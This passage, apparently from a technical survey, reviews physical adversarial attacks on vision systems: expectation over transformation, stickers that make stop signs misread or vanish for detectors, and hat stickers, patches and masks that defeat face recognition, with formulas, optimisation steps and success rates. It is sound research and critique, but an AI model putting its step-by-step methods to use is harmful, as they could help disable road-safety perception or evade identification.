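A week after Lu and colleagues published their claim, Athalye (2017) challenged it in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A network labelled his altered picture of a cat a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, or 0.6 of a pixel on an image 300 pixels wide, restored the label "tabby cat". He then optimised the alterations over random rescalings and produced a picture that fooled the network at every scale he had chosen.

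Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into expectation over transformation (EOT), which Brown and colleagues later used for their toaster patch. The method looks for the altered pattern $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big]$$

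Here $T$ is the range of views the attacker wants to cover, and $t$ is one view drawn from it at random. The first term rises with the probability the network assigns to the target label $y$ in that view. The second penalises visible differences from the original pattern $x$, measured in LAB, a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equal to people. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

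The program repeats five steps:

1. It samples a batch of views, each with its own distance, rotation, lighting and noise.
2. It renders the current pattern as it would look in each view.
3. It computes the loss for each view, which is low when the network favours the target label and the pattern looks like the original.
4. It averages the losses and calculates how the average would change if each part of the pattern changed.
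5. It updates the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

The fourth step requires calculating a gradient through the rendering. In a simple renderer, each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface plus a constant, so the program can calculate how much each point contributed to the result.

Suppose an attacker compares two patterns at three distances. Pattern A succeeds at rates of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.40, and pattern B succeeds at a rate of 0.7 at each distance, an average of 0.70. An attacker who optimises only for the first distance picks A, while one who optimises for the average, as in EOT, picks B. Someone who tests only at the first distance would also conclude that A is the stronger attack.

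A pattern can have a high average rate but do poorly at one view. A third pattern with rates of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 would average 0.73 and beat B, despite usually failing at the last distance. The EOT formula partly corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of probabilities, so very low values reduce the average sharply. If the rates in this example were the network's probabilities for the target, the formula would rank B above the third pattern.

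### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 3D-printed objects. They chose target labels at random, then optimised the surface colours of a turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle, and those of a baseball so that the classifier would label it an espresso. The simulated views covered every rotation of the object, large changes in brightness and errors in the printed colours. The researchers then took 100 photos of each printed object while walking around it.

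| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photo, so ordinary errors cannot explain these results. The results show that a change of angle does not necessarily defeat a printed pattern. But the success rates were 82% and 59%, so the researchers' group, labsix, overstated them when its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), claimed that the objects work "no matter how the objects are looked at".

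The experiment also provides little evidence about distance, because the furthest camera position in the simulated views was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. When a car approaches a sign from 40 m to 10 m, the distance changes by a factor of four. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of views generally requires larger, more visible changes to the object.

### From classifiers to detectors

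The turtle fooled a classifier, whereas Lu and colleagues had attacked a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) returned to this difference. Another group had shown that stop signs with stickers could fool a classifier, but the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN found these signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the other group had removed most of the effect of distance and angle by cropping each photo closely to the sign and resizing it. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern shifts within the box from one frame to the next.

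Two months later, three of the same researchers did fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed videos while approaching real stop signs, then optimised patterns to lower Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign" across the frames. This method also optimised for many views, but it used real footage instead of simulated scenes.

They then printed three patterns, stuck them onto a real sign and filmed it from a moving car. When the first pattern was tested on digital files, the detector found the sign in only 1 of 110 frames. On the printed sign, the detector found it in 121 of 185 frames, or 65%, compared with 58% for an unaltered sign nearby. The second pattern also had little effect in print. Only the third, which changed the sign's appearance drastically, clearly worked. The table combines this pattern's results for two print brightnesses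 against backgrounds of trees and sky.

| Distance | Detector found unaltered sign | Detector found altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 48 of 85 frames (56%) | 14 of 89 frames (16%) |
| Medium | 40 of 51 frames (78%) | 8 of 51 frames (16%) |
| Near | 63 of 69 frames (91%) | 56 of 69 frames (81%) |

The unaltered sign was smaller than the altered one and harder to find, so the comparison probably understates the pattern's effect. Even so, the pattern mostly failed at close range, so a car with this detector would often have found the sign late rather than missed it.

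Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, had much more success by adapting EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one object and classifies each box separately, so their program averages the loss over all the boxes as well as over the simulated views. They changed only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white lettering even when the pattern was strong.

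Indoors, the group photographed each printed sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. The detector's top prediction for one design was "person" in 13 of the 15 photos. The group then drove slowly towards the signs in a car park, starting about 200 feet (60 m) away. Over 405 video frames, the detector labelled the same design a person in 190, detected nothing there in 214 and recognised it as a stop sign in one. It never recognised two other designs as stop signs, in videos of 445 and 367 frames. It correctly identified an unaltered sign beside them in every frame of all three videos.

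These results show that the July 2017 claim is false when the attacker knows the detector, at least at 5 to 15 mph in a car park. A real car might still register the stop sign, since one correct frame in 405 could be enough for a car with spatial memorization. The patterns also transferred poorly to other detectors. When Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photos of one design through seven of them, six found a stop sign in every photo.

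### What simulated views leave out

EOT does not guarantee that a pattern will work from views outside the simulated range. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion of a steeply angled view, and at 60 degrees the detector recognised all three of their strongest designs as stop signs. The simulation for the turtle and baseball included noise, brightness and colour errors, but no motion blur or image compression. It also used plain backgrounds and brightened or darkened the whole image, so it could not represent a shadow or reflection on one part of the object.

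Adding more random variation is only a partial remedy, because a pattern that has to survive every conceivable colour error must be stronger than one made for the errors of a particular printer. Later work has therefore measured the equipment. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a translucent sticker with small dots on the camera lens. They printed 50 colours, recorded how the camera captured them and fitted a simple formula for each of the red, green and blue channels:

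$$\text{observed} = k \cdot \text{printed} + b$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.1 for red. A printed value of 0.8 then reaches the network as $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.66$, and the program can optimise for that value. The researchers also used photos of printed dots to fit the dots' size, opacity and soft edges. In video tests, the finished stickers made a classifier give the chosen wrong label about half the time.

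Another approach uses real photos in the optimisation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with six images and a newer phone. The program computed the loss from the network's outputs for photographed prints, then used a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. Ordinary attacks with changes of at most 16 steps failed after printing, while the new method reduced the network's accuracy to zero in many cases. The new patterns worked poorly as files because the program had optimised them for their printed form. As in 2016, the researchers cropped each image out of its photo before classifying it, so the experiment tested the effects of printing and photography but not of a camera approaching from a distance.

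## Black and white stickers on a stop sign

For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and seven colleagues at the University of Michigan, the University of Washington and other American institutions put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A sign classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign from every position they tried. Lu and colleagues ran the team's stop signs through standard detectors in October 2017. Researchers were still using the team's white-box method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), to test defences in 2026.

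### A pattern that moves with the sign

The attacker picks a wrong label $y^*$, and the program searches for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

$$\arg\min_\delta \; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ confines the pattern to the places where the stickers will go. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a norm that measures the overall size of the change inside the mask. The second is the non-printability score (NPS), which Sharif and colleagues had introduced for glasses frames. The third is the loss $J$ of the network $f_\theta$ for the chosen label, averaged over many views $x_i$ of the sign.

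Expectation over transformation (EOT) also averages over views, but Athalye and colleagues simulated all the views. Eykholt and colleagues thought a simulation could miss physical effects, so they photographed the sign from different distances and angles and in different lighting, then added random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions by computer.

The sign has a different position, size and tilt in each photo, so the alignment function $T_i$ adjusts the pattern to match. If a photo shows the sign at half size and tilted by 10 degrees, $T_i$ shrinks the pattern to half size and tilts it by 10 degrees before the program adds it to the photo. The program can then optimise one set of stickers, in fixed places on the sign, for all the photos together.

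### Finding the weak spots of a sign

The group noticed that the same attack worked better in some places on the sign than in others. To find the better places, they ran the program twice, once with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and once with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose that changing pixel A by one unit moves the network's output by 2, changing pixel B by one unit moves it by 1, and the attacker needs to move it by 2. The attacker can change A alone by 1, or change A by 0.8 and B by 0.4. The first option has an L1 norm of 1 and the second 1.2, so a program that minimises L1 changes only A. The L2 norms are 1 and about 0.89, so a program that minimises L2 spreads the change over both pixels.

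In the first run, the mask covered the whole sign and the program used L1, which concentrated the changes where they had the most effect. The researchers looked at the result and placed sticker shapes over those regions. They then ran the program again with L2 and a mask limited to the stickers.

They chose shapes that resemble graffiti, because people often see vandalised signs and don't find them unusual. One design spelled LOVE and HATE, and another looked like abstract art made of black and white blocks. The idea is plausible, but the group did not test it on drivers or pedestrians. Chen and colleagues, whose *ShapeShifter* signs fooled a detector in a car park, conceded that people would probably notice their patterns but still recognise a stop sign.

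*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that the stickers are conspicuous and that the attack is needlessly difficult. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes less expertise, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, since the wind can blow signs over. This objection is strong if the attacker only wants one car to miss one sign, but weaker if the attack has to last, because a road crew will probably replace a fallen sign sooner than one with graffiti on it.

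### Fifteen positions and a slow drive

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had built. They trained LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a dataset of US road signs. It labelled 91% of the test signs correctly. The second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on the German GTSRB dataset and reached 95.7%. Because they had no German stop sign available, they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with American ones.

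For the stationary test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. They tried angles of up to 60 degrees at 5 feet, but only 0 and 15 degrees at 15 and 20 feet, and only straight ahead beyond 20 feet. An attack counted as a success if the network gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and had recognised the unaltered sign from the same position.

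For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and filmed while driving at up to 20 mph straight towards the sign, starting about 250 feet (76 m) away. They classified every tenth frame. Both classifiers received images cropped to the sign. LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered signs in every stationary photo and every sampled frame.

| Altered sign | Network | Chosen label | Stationary positions | Drive-by frames |
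|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full-size poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Stop sign with LOVE and HATE stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (67%) | not tested |
| Stop sign with black and white blocks | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with black and white blocks | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
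| Right-turn sign, poster with faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73%) | not tested |

The poster was the strongest attack, with an average probability of about 81% for the wrong label, but it replaces the whole face of the sign. The blocks leave most of the real sign visible, and some of them succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

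All five failures of the LOVE and HATE stickers came at 5 or 10 feet, so this design worked better from further away. At 10 feet, GTSRB-CNN misclassified the sign with 98% confidence from straight ahead and 77% confidence at 30 degrees, but correctly classified it as a stop sign with 75% confidence at 15 degrees, so success did not decline steadily as the angle grew. With only one result per position, a slightly different photo might have changed several of these outcomes.

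Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify only some of the frames and take a majority vote. An attack that works in 84.8% of frames would easily change the result of such a vote. But it might not fool a car with spatial memorization, for which one correct detection can be enough.

The method also worked on Inception-v3, a standard classifier of everyday objects that the group had not trained. The classifier labeled a microwave with a sticker on it as a "phone" in 9 of 10 photos taken from 2 to 20 feet away. It labeled a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photos taken from 8 to 32 inches away, and mislabeled the mug in the other four photos too.

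### What the cropping removed

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand so that the altered signs matched the images for which the program had computed the pattern. The classifiers then received each crop at 32 × 32 pixels. A driver's camera does not supply signs already cropped.

At that size, one pixel covers about 2.4 cm of a stop sign 76 cm wide. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example, the sign is 32 pixels wide at about 24 m. At closer distances, the camera records more detail than the classifier uses, and resizing discards the excess. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same picture from 12 m as from 1.5 m, so the pattern's success at both distances is less impressive.

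Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photos and videos that Eykholt's group had published, and both recognised the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Both found the stop sign in every photo, and they also detected the altered signs well in full-resolution videos that Eykholt's group sent on request. Lu and colleagues did not report frame counts because they considered the effect too obvious to need a significance test.

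Besides pointing to the shifting boxes, they suspected that the classifiers were easy to fool because their input images had low resolution. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 × 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers received, so a sticker may have to influence many more pixels. A detector also processes the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes.

Eykholt and colleagues later measured part of the effect of cropping by retesting the black and white blocks on randomly cropped images that kept most of the sign in view. The rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but LISA-CNN still misread the sign 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN always did.

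This makes it unlikely that shifted crops alone explain why the detectors recognised the signs. The detectors Lu and colleagues used had to find the sign in the full scene, but they were also different networks, trained on different data, and nobody had optimised the stickers for them. The stickers might have failed on another classifier too. A fair test of whether detectors resist such attacks required stickers optimised for a detector.

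### Stickers computed for a detector

Eykholt's group, now with Florian Tramèr of Stanford, first replied in December 2017 with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They put two new stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it. YOLO v2, a newer version of the detector, detected the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the full method and results, including three changes to RP2.

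The first change was to the loss. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. A hiding attack fails if any one of them reports a stop sign, so the program minimises the highest score:

$$J_d = \max_{s,\,b} \; P_{s,b}$$

Here $P_{s,b}$ is the probability that the detector assigns to a stop sign in box $b$ of cell $s$. Suppose the detector reports any sign that scores above 25%, and two boxes score 80% and 60%. If the program pushes only the first score below 25%, the detector still reports the sign from the second box. The maximum is then 60%, so the program lowers the second score next.

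For the second change, the program placed and rotated the sign at random in every round. The group's first patterns had stopped working when the sign moved, because different cells then had to detect it. Finally, the researchers replaced the norm with total variation (TV), since the norm had produced pixelated patterns that lost their effect at a distance.

The researchers tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers at the top and bottom of a real sign. Each video began 30 feet (9 m) away and ended when the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not find a stop sign. The researchers optimised the patterns only for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the patterns transfer to a different detector.

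| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

These results answer Lu and colleagues' main argument, because stickers that cover only part of a real sign hid it from a detector in most frames. The transfer results are less convincing, because Faster R-CNN still found the stickered sign in about four out of five outdoor frames, even though it reported only detections with at least 80% confidence. The group also gave no rates for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so the stickers may not have caused all of the misses.

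YOLO v2 often detected the stickered sign again when part of the sign left the picture, presumably because part of the pattern was missing. The poster did not have this weakness, because some of its pattern stayed in view until the end.

The paper also describes an appearing attack, in which a sticker makes the detector report a stop sign that isn't there. The program that designs the sticker first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains some object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign. With several copies of the sticker on an office wall and a cupboard, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera stayed within 10 feet of the stickers, and the paper calls these results preliminary.

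### From missed frames to a missed stop

A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 m to stop, even if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². The videos began 9 m (30 feet) from the sign, a distance the car would cover in about 0.7 seconds at that speed. The 2018 test therefore left out the distances at which such a car would have to detect the sign. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that poor light, distance and sharp angles can erase the details of a pattern. They also left open whether the attack would work on a complete driving system.

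In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) evaluated how representative attacks that hide stop signs affect the whole driving system. None of the attacks caused a system-level failure such as a traffic violation. The team wrote that other researchers had optimised these attacks with an unrealistic mix of sign sizes and had ignored how the vehicle moves and how the driving system reacts.

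The mix of sign sizes used in training affects the distance at which the pattern is strongest. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign from 60 m to 10 m at constant speed, filming with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The sign grows from about 13 to 76 pixels wide. Half of the frames come from beyond 35 m, where it is less than 22 pixels wide. If the attacker's program draws sizes evenly between 13 and 76 pixels, only about 14% of its training views are that small. The pattern will then be strongest in close views, when the car's software may already have triggered a stop.

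Later road tests of detector attacks have started further away. For *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign with the *ShapeShifter* method and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 m. The sign fooled the vehicle's object detector at 25 m and 20 m. A second network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, still found the sign at both distances because the researchers had optimised the pattern only against the detector.

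### One sticker for several signs

The RP2 program computes a new pattern for each type of sign. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a plain black or white rectangle that would work in the same place on any sign. They tested the stickers only digitally, by editing them into Google Street View images.

The attack is black-box. A program overlays the outlines of the signs to find the area they have in common. It then tries one or two rectangles, in many sizes, at every position in that area and keeps the position with the highest average confidence in wrong labels.

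The test used LISA-CNN and one image each of a stop, a yield and a merge sign. A single black sticker made the network label all three as pedestrian crossings, with confidences of 87%, 65% and 88%. One or two white stickers fooled it on the stop and merge signs but not on the yield sign. The other three combinations of two stickers fooled it on all three signs.

Calling these stickers universal goes well beyond the evidence. Etim and Szefer chose the sticker positions using the same three images on which they reported success, so they did not show that the stickers work on a fourth sign, or even on another photo of the same stop sign. The most effective size for a single black sticker was 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions. A rectangle that large can hide much of the word or symbol, so the network may have failed simply because too little of the sign was visible.

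### Patterns along the edge

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, used a narrow ring along the sign's edge that leaves the middle free and covers on average less than 10% of the image. People look mainly at the number or arrow in the middle, so they expected drivers to overlook a ring whose colours match the rest of the sign.

A generator network designs the ring for each image. Its training uses EOT to lower the classifier's score for the correct label, and also penalises differences in colour and texture between the ring and the sign. The texture penalty has the weight

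$$g(\Delta E) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(12 - \Delta E)}}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the colour difference in LAB, the scale that Athalye and colleagues also used. At a difference of 14 the weight is about 0.0003, at 12 it is 0.5, and at 10 it is 0.9997. The program therefore matches the colours first and works on the texture only once they are close, since nobody would notice a good texture in the wrong colour.

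In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese signs, the best training rounds fooled four classifiers between 80% and 92% of the time. Any wrong label counted as a success, so these rates are easier to reach than RP2's rates for chosen labels.

For the physical test, the group printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 m away and at angles of up to 15 degrees. The prints fooled GTSRB-CNN, the network the group had computed them for, in 78.3% of cases. Three other classifiers failed on 43% to 52% of them, although the group had picked the examples that transferred best in the digital tests. All four had recognised the unaltered prints.

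Success fell as the distance grew, and even the longest distance tested was short. An A4 sheet at 1.5 m looks about as wide as a full-size stop sign at 5.4 m. The group also cropped each photo before classifying it, so Lu and colleagues' objection to the 2017 stickers applies to this test too. As evidence that the ring is inconspicuous, Ji and colleagues gave image-similarity scores computed by software. They left tests with people for future work.

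The RP2 method still fools newer classifiers, at least at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stuck two printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m. Four modern networks, two of them based on the transformer design that came into use for images after 2017, classified each photo. They labelled only 6 of the 16 cases correctly, although the researchers had computed the bars for other models. Versions of the same networks trained with a new defence labelled 12 correctly.

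## Hat stickers and face masks against systems that compare faces by similarity

The glasses of 2016 and 2019 fooled networks that chose among 10 or 143 known people. Developers must retrain such a network whenever someone joins the list, which is inconvenient for an office with new staff every month. Systems that compare embeddings can enroll a new person without retraining, because their network, usually trained on millions of photos of tens of thousands of people, can also represent faces that were not in its training data. Researchers call this open-set recognition, and the older kind closed-set. Most of the attacks below target ArcFace, a strong open-set network whose weights anyone can download.

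### How the threshold decides

These systems usually measure how alike two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the closest match only if its similarity exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40, two photos of the same person have a similarity of 0.70, and an impersonator's photo has a similarity of 0.05 to the target's. A dodger has to lower the 0.70 by more than 0.30, and the impersonator has to raise the 0.05 by more than 0.35. A similarity of 0.70 means an angle of 46 degrees between the embeddings, 0.40 means 66 degrees and 0.05 means 87 degrees, so each attacker has to turn an embedding by about 21 degrees. But the dodger can turn it in any direction away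 from their own stored embedding, while the impersonator has to turn it towards the target's, and most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions don't lead close to it.

Raising the threshold helps the dodger and hinders the impersonator. At 0.60, the dodger has to lower the similarity by only 0.10, while the impersonator has to raise it by 0.55. Komkov and Petiushko's *AdvHat* (2019), which describes an attack with a hat sticker, gives ArcFace thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823 on a standard benchmark, depending on how many false matches the operator tolerates. At 0.823, the system in the example would reject the genuine match, which scores 0.70, even without an attack. Because the success rate depends so heavily on the threshold, the paper reports similarities instead of success rates.

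### A paper sticker on a hat

The *AdvHat* attack uses a rectangular colour print on the front of a hat, just above the face. A flat print bends around the hat and tilts with it, so the program simulates both. It treats the bent sticker as part of a parabola, $z = bx^2$, where $x$ is the sideways distance from the middle, $z$ is the depth and $b$ sets how sharply the sticker curves. Paper bends but doesn't stretch, so the formula for the length of a parabola links the distance $s$ along the paper to $x$:

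$$s = b\left(x\sqrt{x^2 + \frac{1}{4b^2}} + \frac{1}{4b^2}\ln\frac{x + \sqrt{x^2 + \frac{1}{4b^2}}}{1/(2b)}\right)$$

For a sticker 13 cm wide with $b$ = 0.05 per centimetre, the edges lie about 1.9 cm further back than the middle. From the front, they appear 6.1 cm from the middle instead of 6.5 cm, and a thin stripe at the edge looks about 15% narrower than the same stripe in the middle.

The program then rotates the curved sticker by an angle $\theta$ to represent the slope of the hat. Because the edges lie further back than the middle, the rotation moves them up or down relative to it, by about 0.6 cm at 20 degrees, so the sticker looks arched. During the optimisation, the program slightly varies the curve, the angle and the sticker's position, a form of expectation over transformation (EOT). It minimises the sum of a total variation (TV) penalty and the similarity between the face with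 the sticker and the wearer's stored embedding.

Komkov and Petiushko tested the stickers on ten people aged 5 to 36, each with a personal sticker. They compared photos in the hat with and without the sticker, so the hat cannot explain the difference. The sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 for everyone except the two children under ten, whose photos matched less well to begin with. For a genuine pair at 0.70, such a drop leaves less than 0.20, which is below every threshold in the ArcFace range. They also compared the photos with 1,000 other people from a public dataset. Almost always, at least one of those people matched the wearer better than the wearer's own stored embedding did, although the stickers were not designed to do this.

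Four of the ten then wore the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The similarities were higher than in the first test, but the attack still worked. It was strongest when the wearer leaned forward, with similarities below 0.2, and weakened gradually as the wearer raised their head and less of the sticker faced the camera. Komkov and Petiushko cautioned that this test was very small. The stickers also lowered the similarity on other face networks, but by less.

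### Do glasses fail against ArcFace?

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) state that the early eyeglass attacks fail against networks such as ArcFace, and they cite *AdvHat* as having verified this. But in *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko tested hat stickers and did not try the glasses on ArcFace. They did criticize the 2016 glasses study by Sharif and colleagues for attacking older, closed-set networks, varying the head angle and lighting little, and using a shape that is awkward to make. These are reasons to doubt that the old patterns would work on ArcFace, but they are not test results. Zheng and colleagues also write that the eyeglass studies ignored changes in lighting, which is wrong for the 2019 study because it used a dimmable lamp to vary the light.

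*On adversarial patches*, a 2019 paper by Petiushko and four other researchers, reports a more direct test. Two of the five acted as attackers, each trying to make ArcFace recognise them as someone else. The patches were grey because printers reproduce grey more reliably than colour. To learn how a patch would sit on a face, the team first printed a chessboard pattern in the shape of the patch, photographed it on the wearer with the head at several angles, and marked the corners of the squares. The program could then fit the patch design to each photo square by square.

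Without a patch, the wearer's similarity to his own embedding was between 0.65 and 0.70, and his similarity to the target was below 0.30. The table gives the averages for printed patches.

| Patch | Test photos | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large eyeglass frame | 5 | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead sticker | 3 | 0.323 | 0.391 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the system would on average have accepted the wearer as neither himself nor the target, so both patches work for dodging and fail for impersonation. At 0.328, the lowest value in the ArcFace range, it would have accepted him as the target. The early claim of failure is therefore too strong, at least for dodging, although this frame was large (16.5 by 6.4 cm) and came from a program written for ArcFace. A third patch, worn on the nose, worked in image files but not in real photos, even when the team enlarged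 it.

The glasses lost more similarity to the target in the move to new photos than in printing. The similarity was 0.648 on the 14 photos used in the optimisation, 0.451 on three other photos with the pattern pasted in digitally, and 0.363 on the photos of the printed frame. The larger first drop occurred because much of the pattern had fitted the particular photos rather than the person.

*FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition under attack, gives another reason to doubt the claim. In its tests, open-set systems were more vulnerable than closed-set ones to several types of attack, and ArcFace tended to resist attacks better than other networks. The old glasses may therefore do badly against ArcFace, but not because it compares embeddings.

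### Training a sticker from easy to hard conditions

Zheng and colleagues' method, PadvFace, accounts for changes that *AdvHat* had left out. It computes a 13 by 5.8 cm colour sticker for the forehead. The team printed 512 colours, photographed them and trained a small network to predict how each printed colour would look in a photo. In each round, the program passes the sticker through this network, bends and tilts it with the *AdvHat* method, and pastes it onto one of four photos of the wearer (happy, sad, neutral or open-mouthed). It then shifts, turns and rescales the whole face and changes its brightness and contrast.

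Ordinary EOT gives all these conditions equal weight from the start. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the hardest ones then pull the search towards a poor solution, so their program begins with more weight on the easy ones. For dodging, the loss in condition $i$ is $L_i = (1 + \cos_i)/2$, where $\cos_i$ is the wearer's remaining similarity to himself. The condition's weight is

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{L_i}{\lambda}$$

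and the program raises $\lambda$ in three stages, so that the average weight goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1. Suppose the similarity is 0.10 with a neutral face and 0.40 with an open mouth, which gives losses of 0.55 and 0.70. In the opening stage, $\lambda$ is 1.25 and the weights are 0.56 and 0.44. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.82 and 0.78 in the middle stage and equal at the end. The preference for easy conditions is therefore mild in this example, and it fades as training goes on.

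The team tested ten wearers against ArcFace. The camera was 50 cm away on a cross-shaped rail, which moved it through the same angles every time, up to 5 degrees sideways and 2 degrees up or down. This made the comparison between methods fairer than it would have been if people had turned their heads. The main test used normal light and a neutral expression.

| Goal | No sticker | *AdvHat* method | PadvFace |
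|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging (lower is better) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Impersonation (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.40, nine of the ten PadvFace wearers would have dodged recognition based on their average similarities, compared with seven using the *AdvHat* method. Only two of the ten PadvFace impersonators would have been accepted, and none using the *AdvHat* method. The dodgers started from an unusually high similarity because the stored photo came from the same set-up as the test photos. Dodging would be easier against an older or worse photo.

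Modelling the printed colours strengthened the attack for all three wearers on whom the team tested it separately, lowering their similarities from 0.29 to 0.22, from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.16. The evidence for the easy-to-hard schedule is weaker, because the team compared it with ordinary EOT only in simulation and for one wearer.

In the tests with other lighting and expressions, training for these changes lowered the three dodgers' average similarities. However, one dodger's similarity stayed above 0.40 in every condition and reached 0.54 with an open mouth. The same pattern-making program can evidently protect one face and leave another recognisable. Zheng and colleagues called the performance of current attacks "far from satisfactory", even though they had not tried to hide the sticker from people.

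### One pattern for many wearers

Each of these stickers belongs to one person. To find a universal pattern, a program can lower the similarity on average over many people:

$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(A(x_i, p)),\, e_i\big)$$

Here $A$ puts the pattern $p$ on a photo $x_i$ of person $i$, $f$ computes the embedding and $e_i$ is that person's stored embedding.

In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues printed a universal pattern on a fabric face mask. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mask lowered ArcFace's average similarity by 0.554 on a dataset of celebrity photos, and that surveillance cameras re-identified the wearer in only 3.34% of cases. A drop that large would reduce the genuine similarity of 0.70 in the example to about 0.15. Some of the drop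 probably comes from the fabric, since a plain mask also hides the nose and mouth. *FACESEC* found that adversarial masks were usually among the more effective attacks, even against networks trained on attacked images.

Kaznacheev and colleagues made a forehead patch called GaP without using a gradient. The program needs only the similarity score that ArcFace gives for two photos, so the attack is black-box. It starts with a blank grey patch and repeats three steps:

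1. It generates 32 random soft-edged ovals, known as Gaussian blobs, with different sizes, angles and brightness.
2. It adds each blob to the current patch in turn, mirrors it so that the patch stays symmetrical, and asks for the similarity scores.
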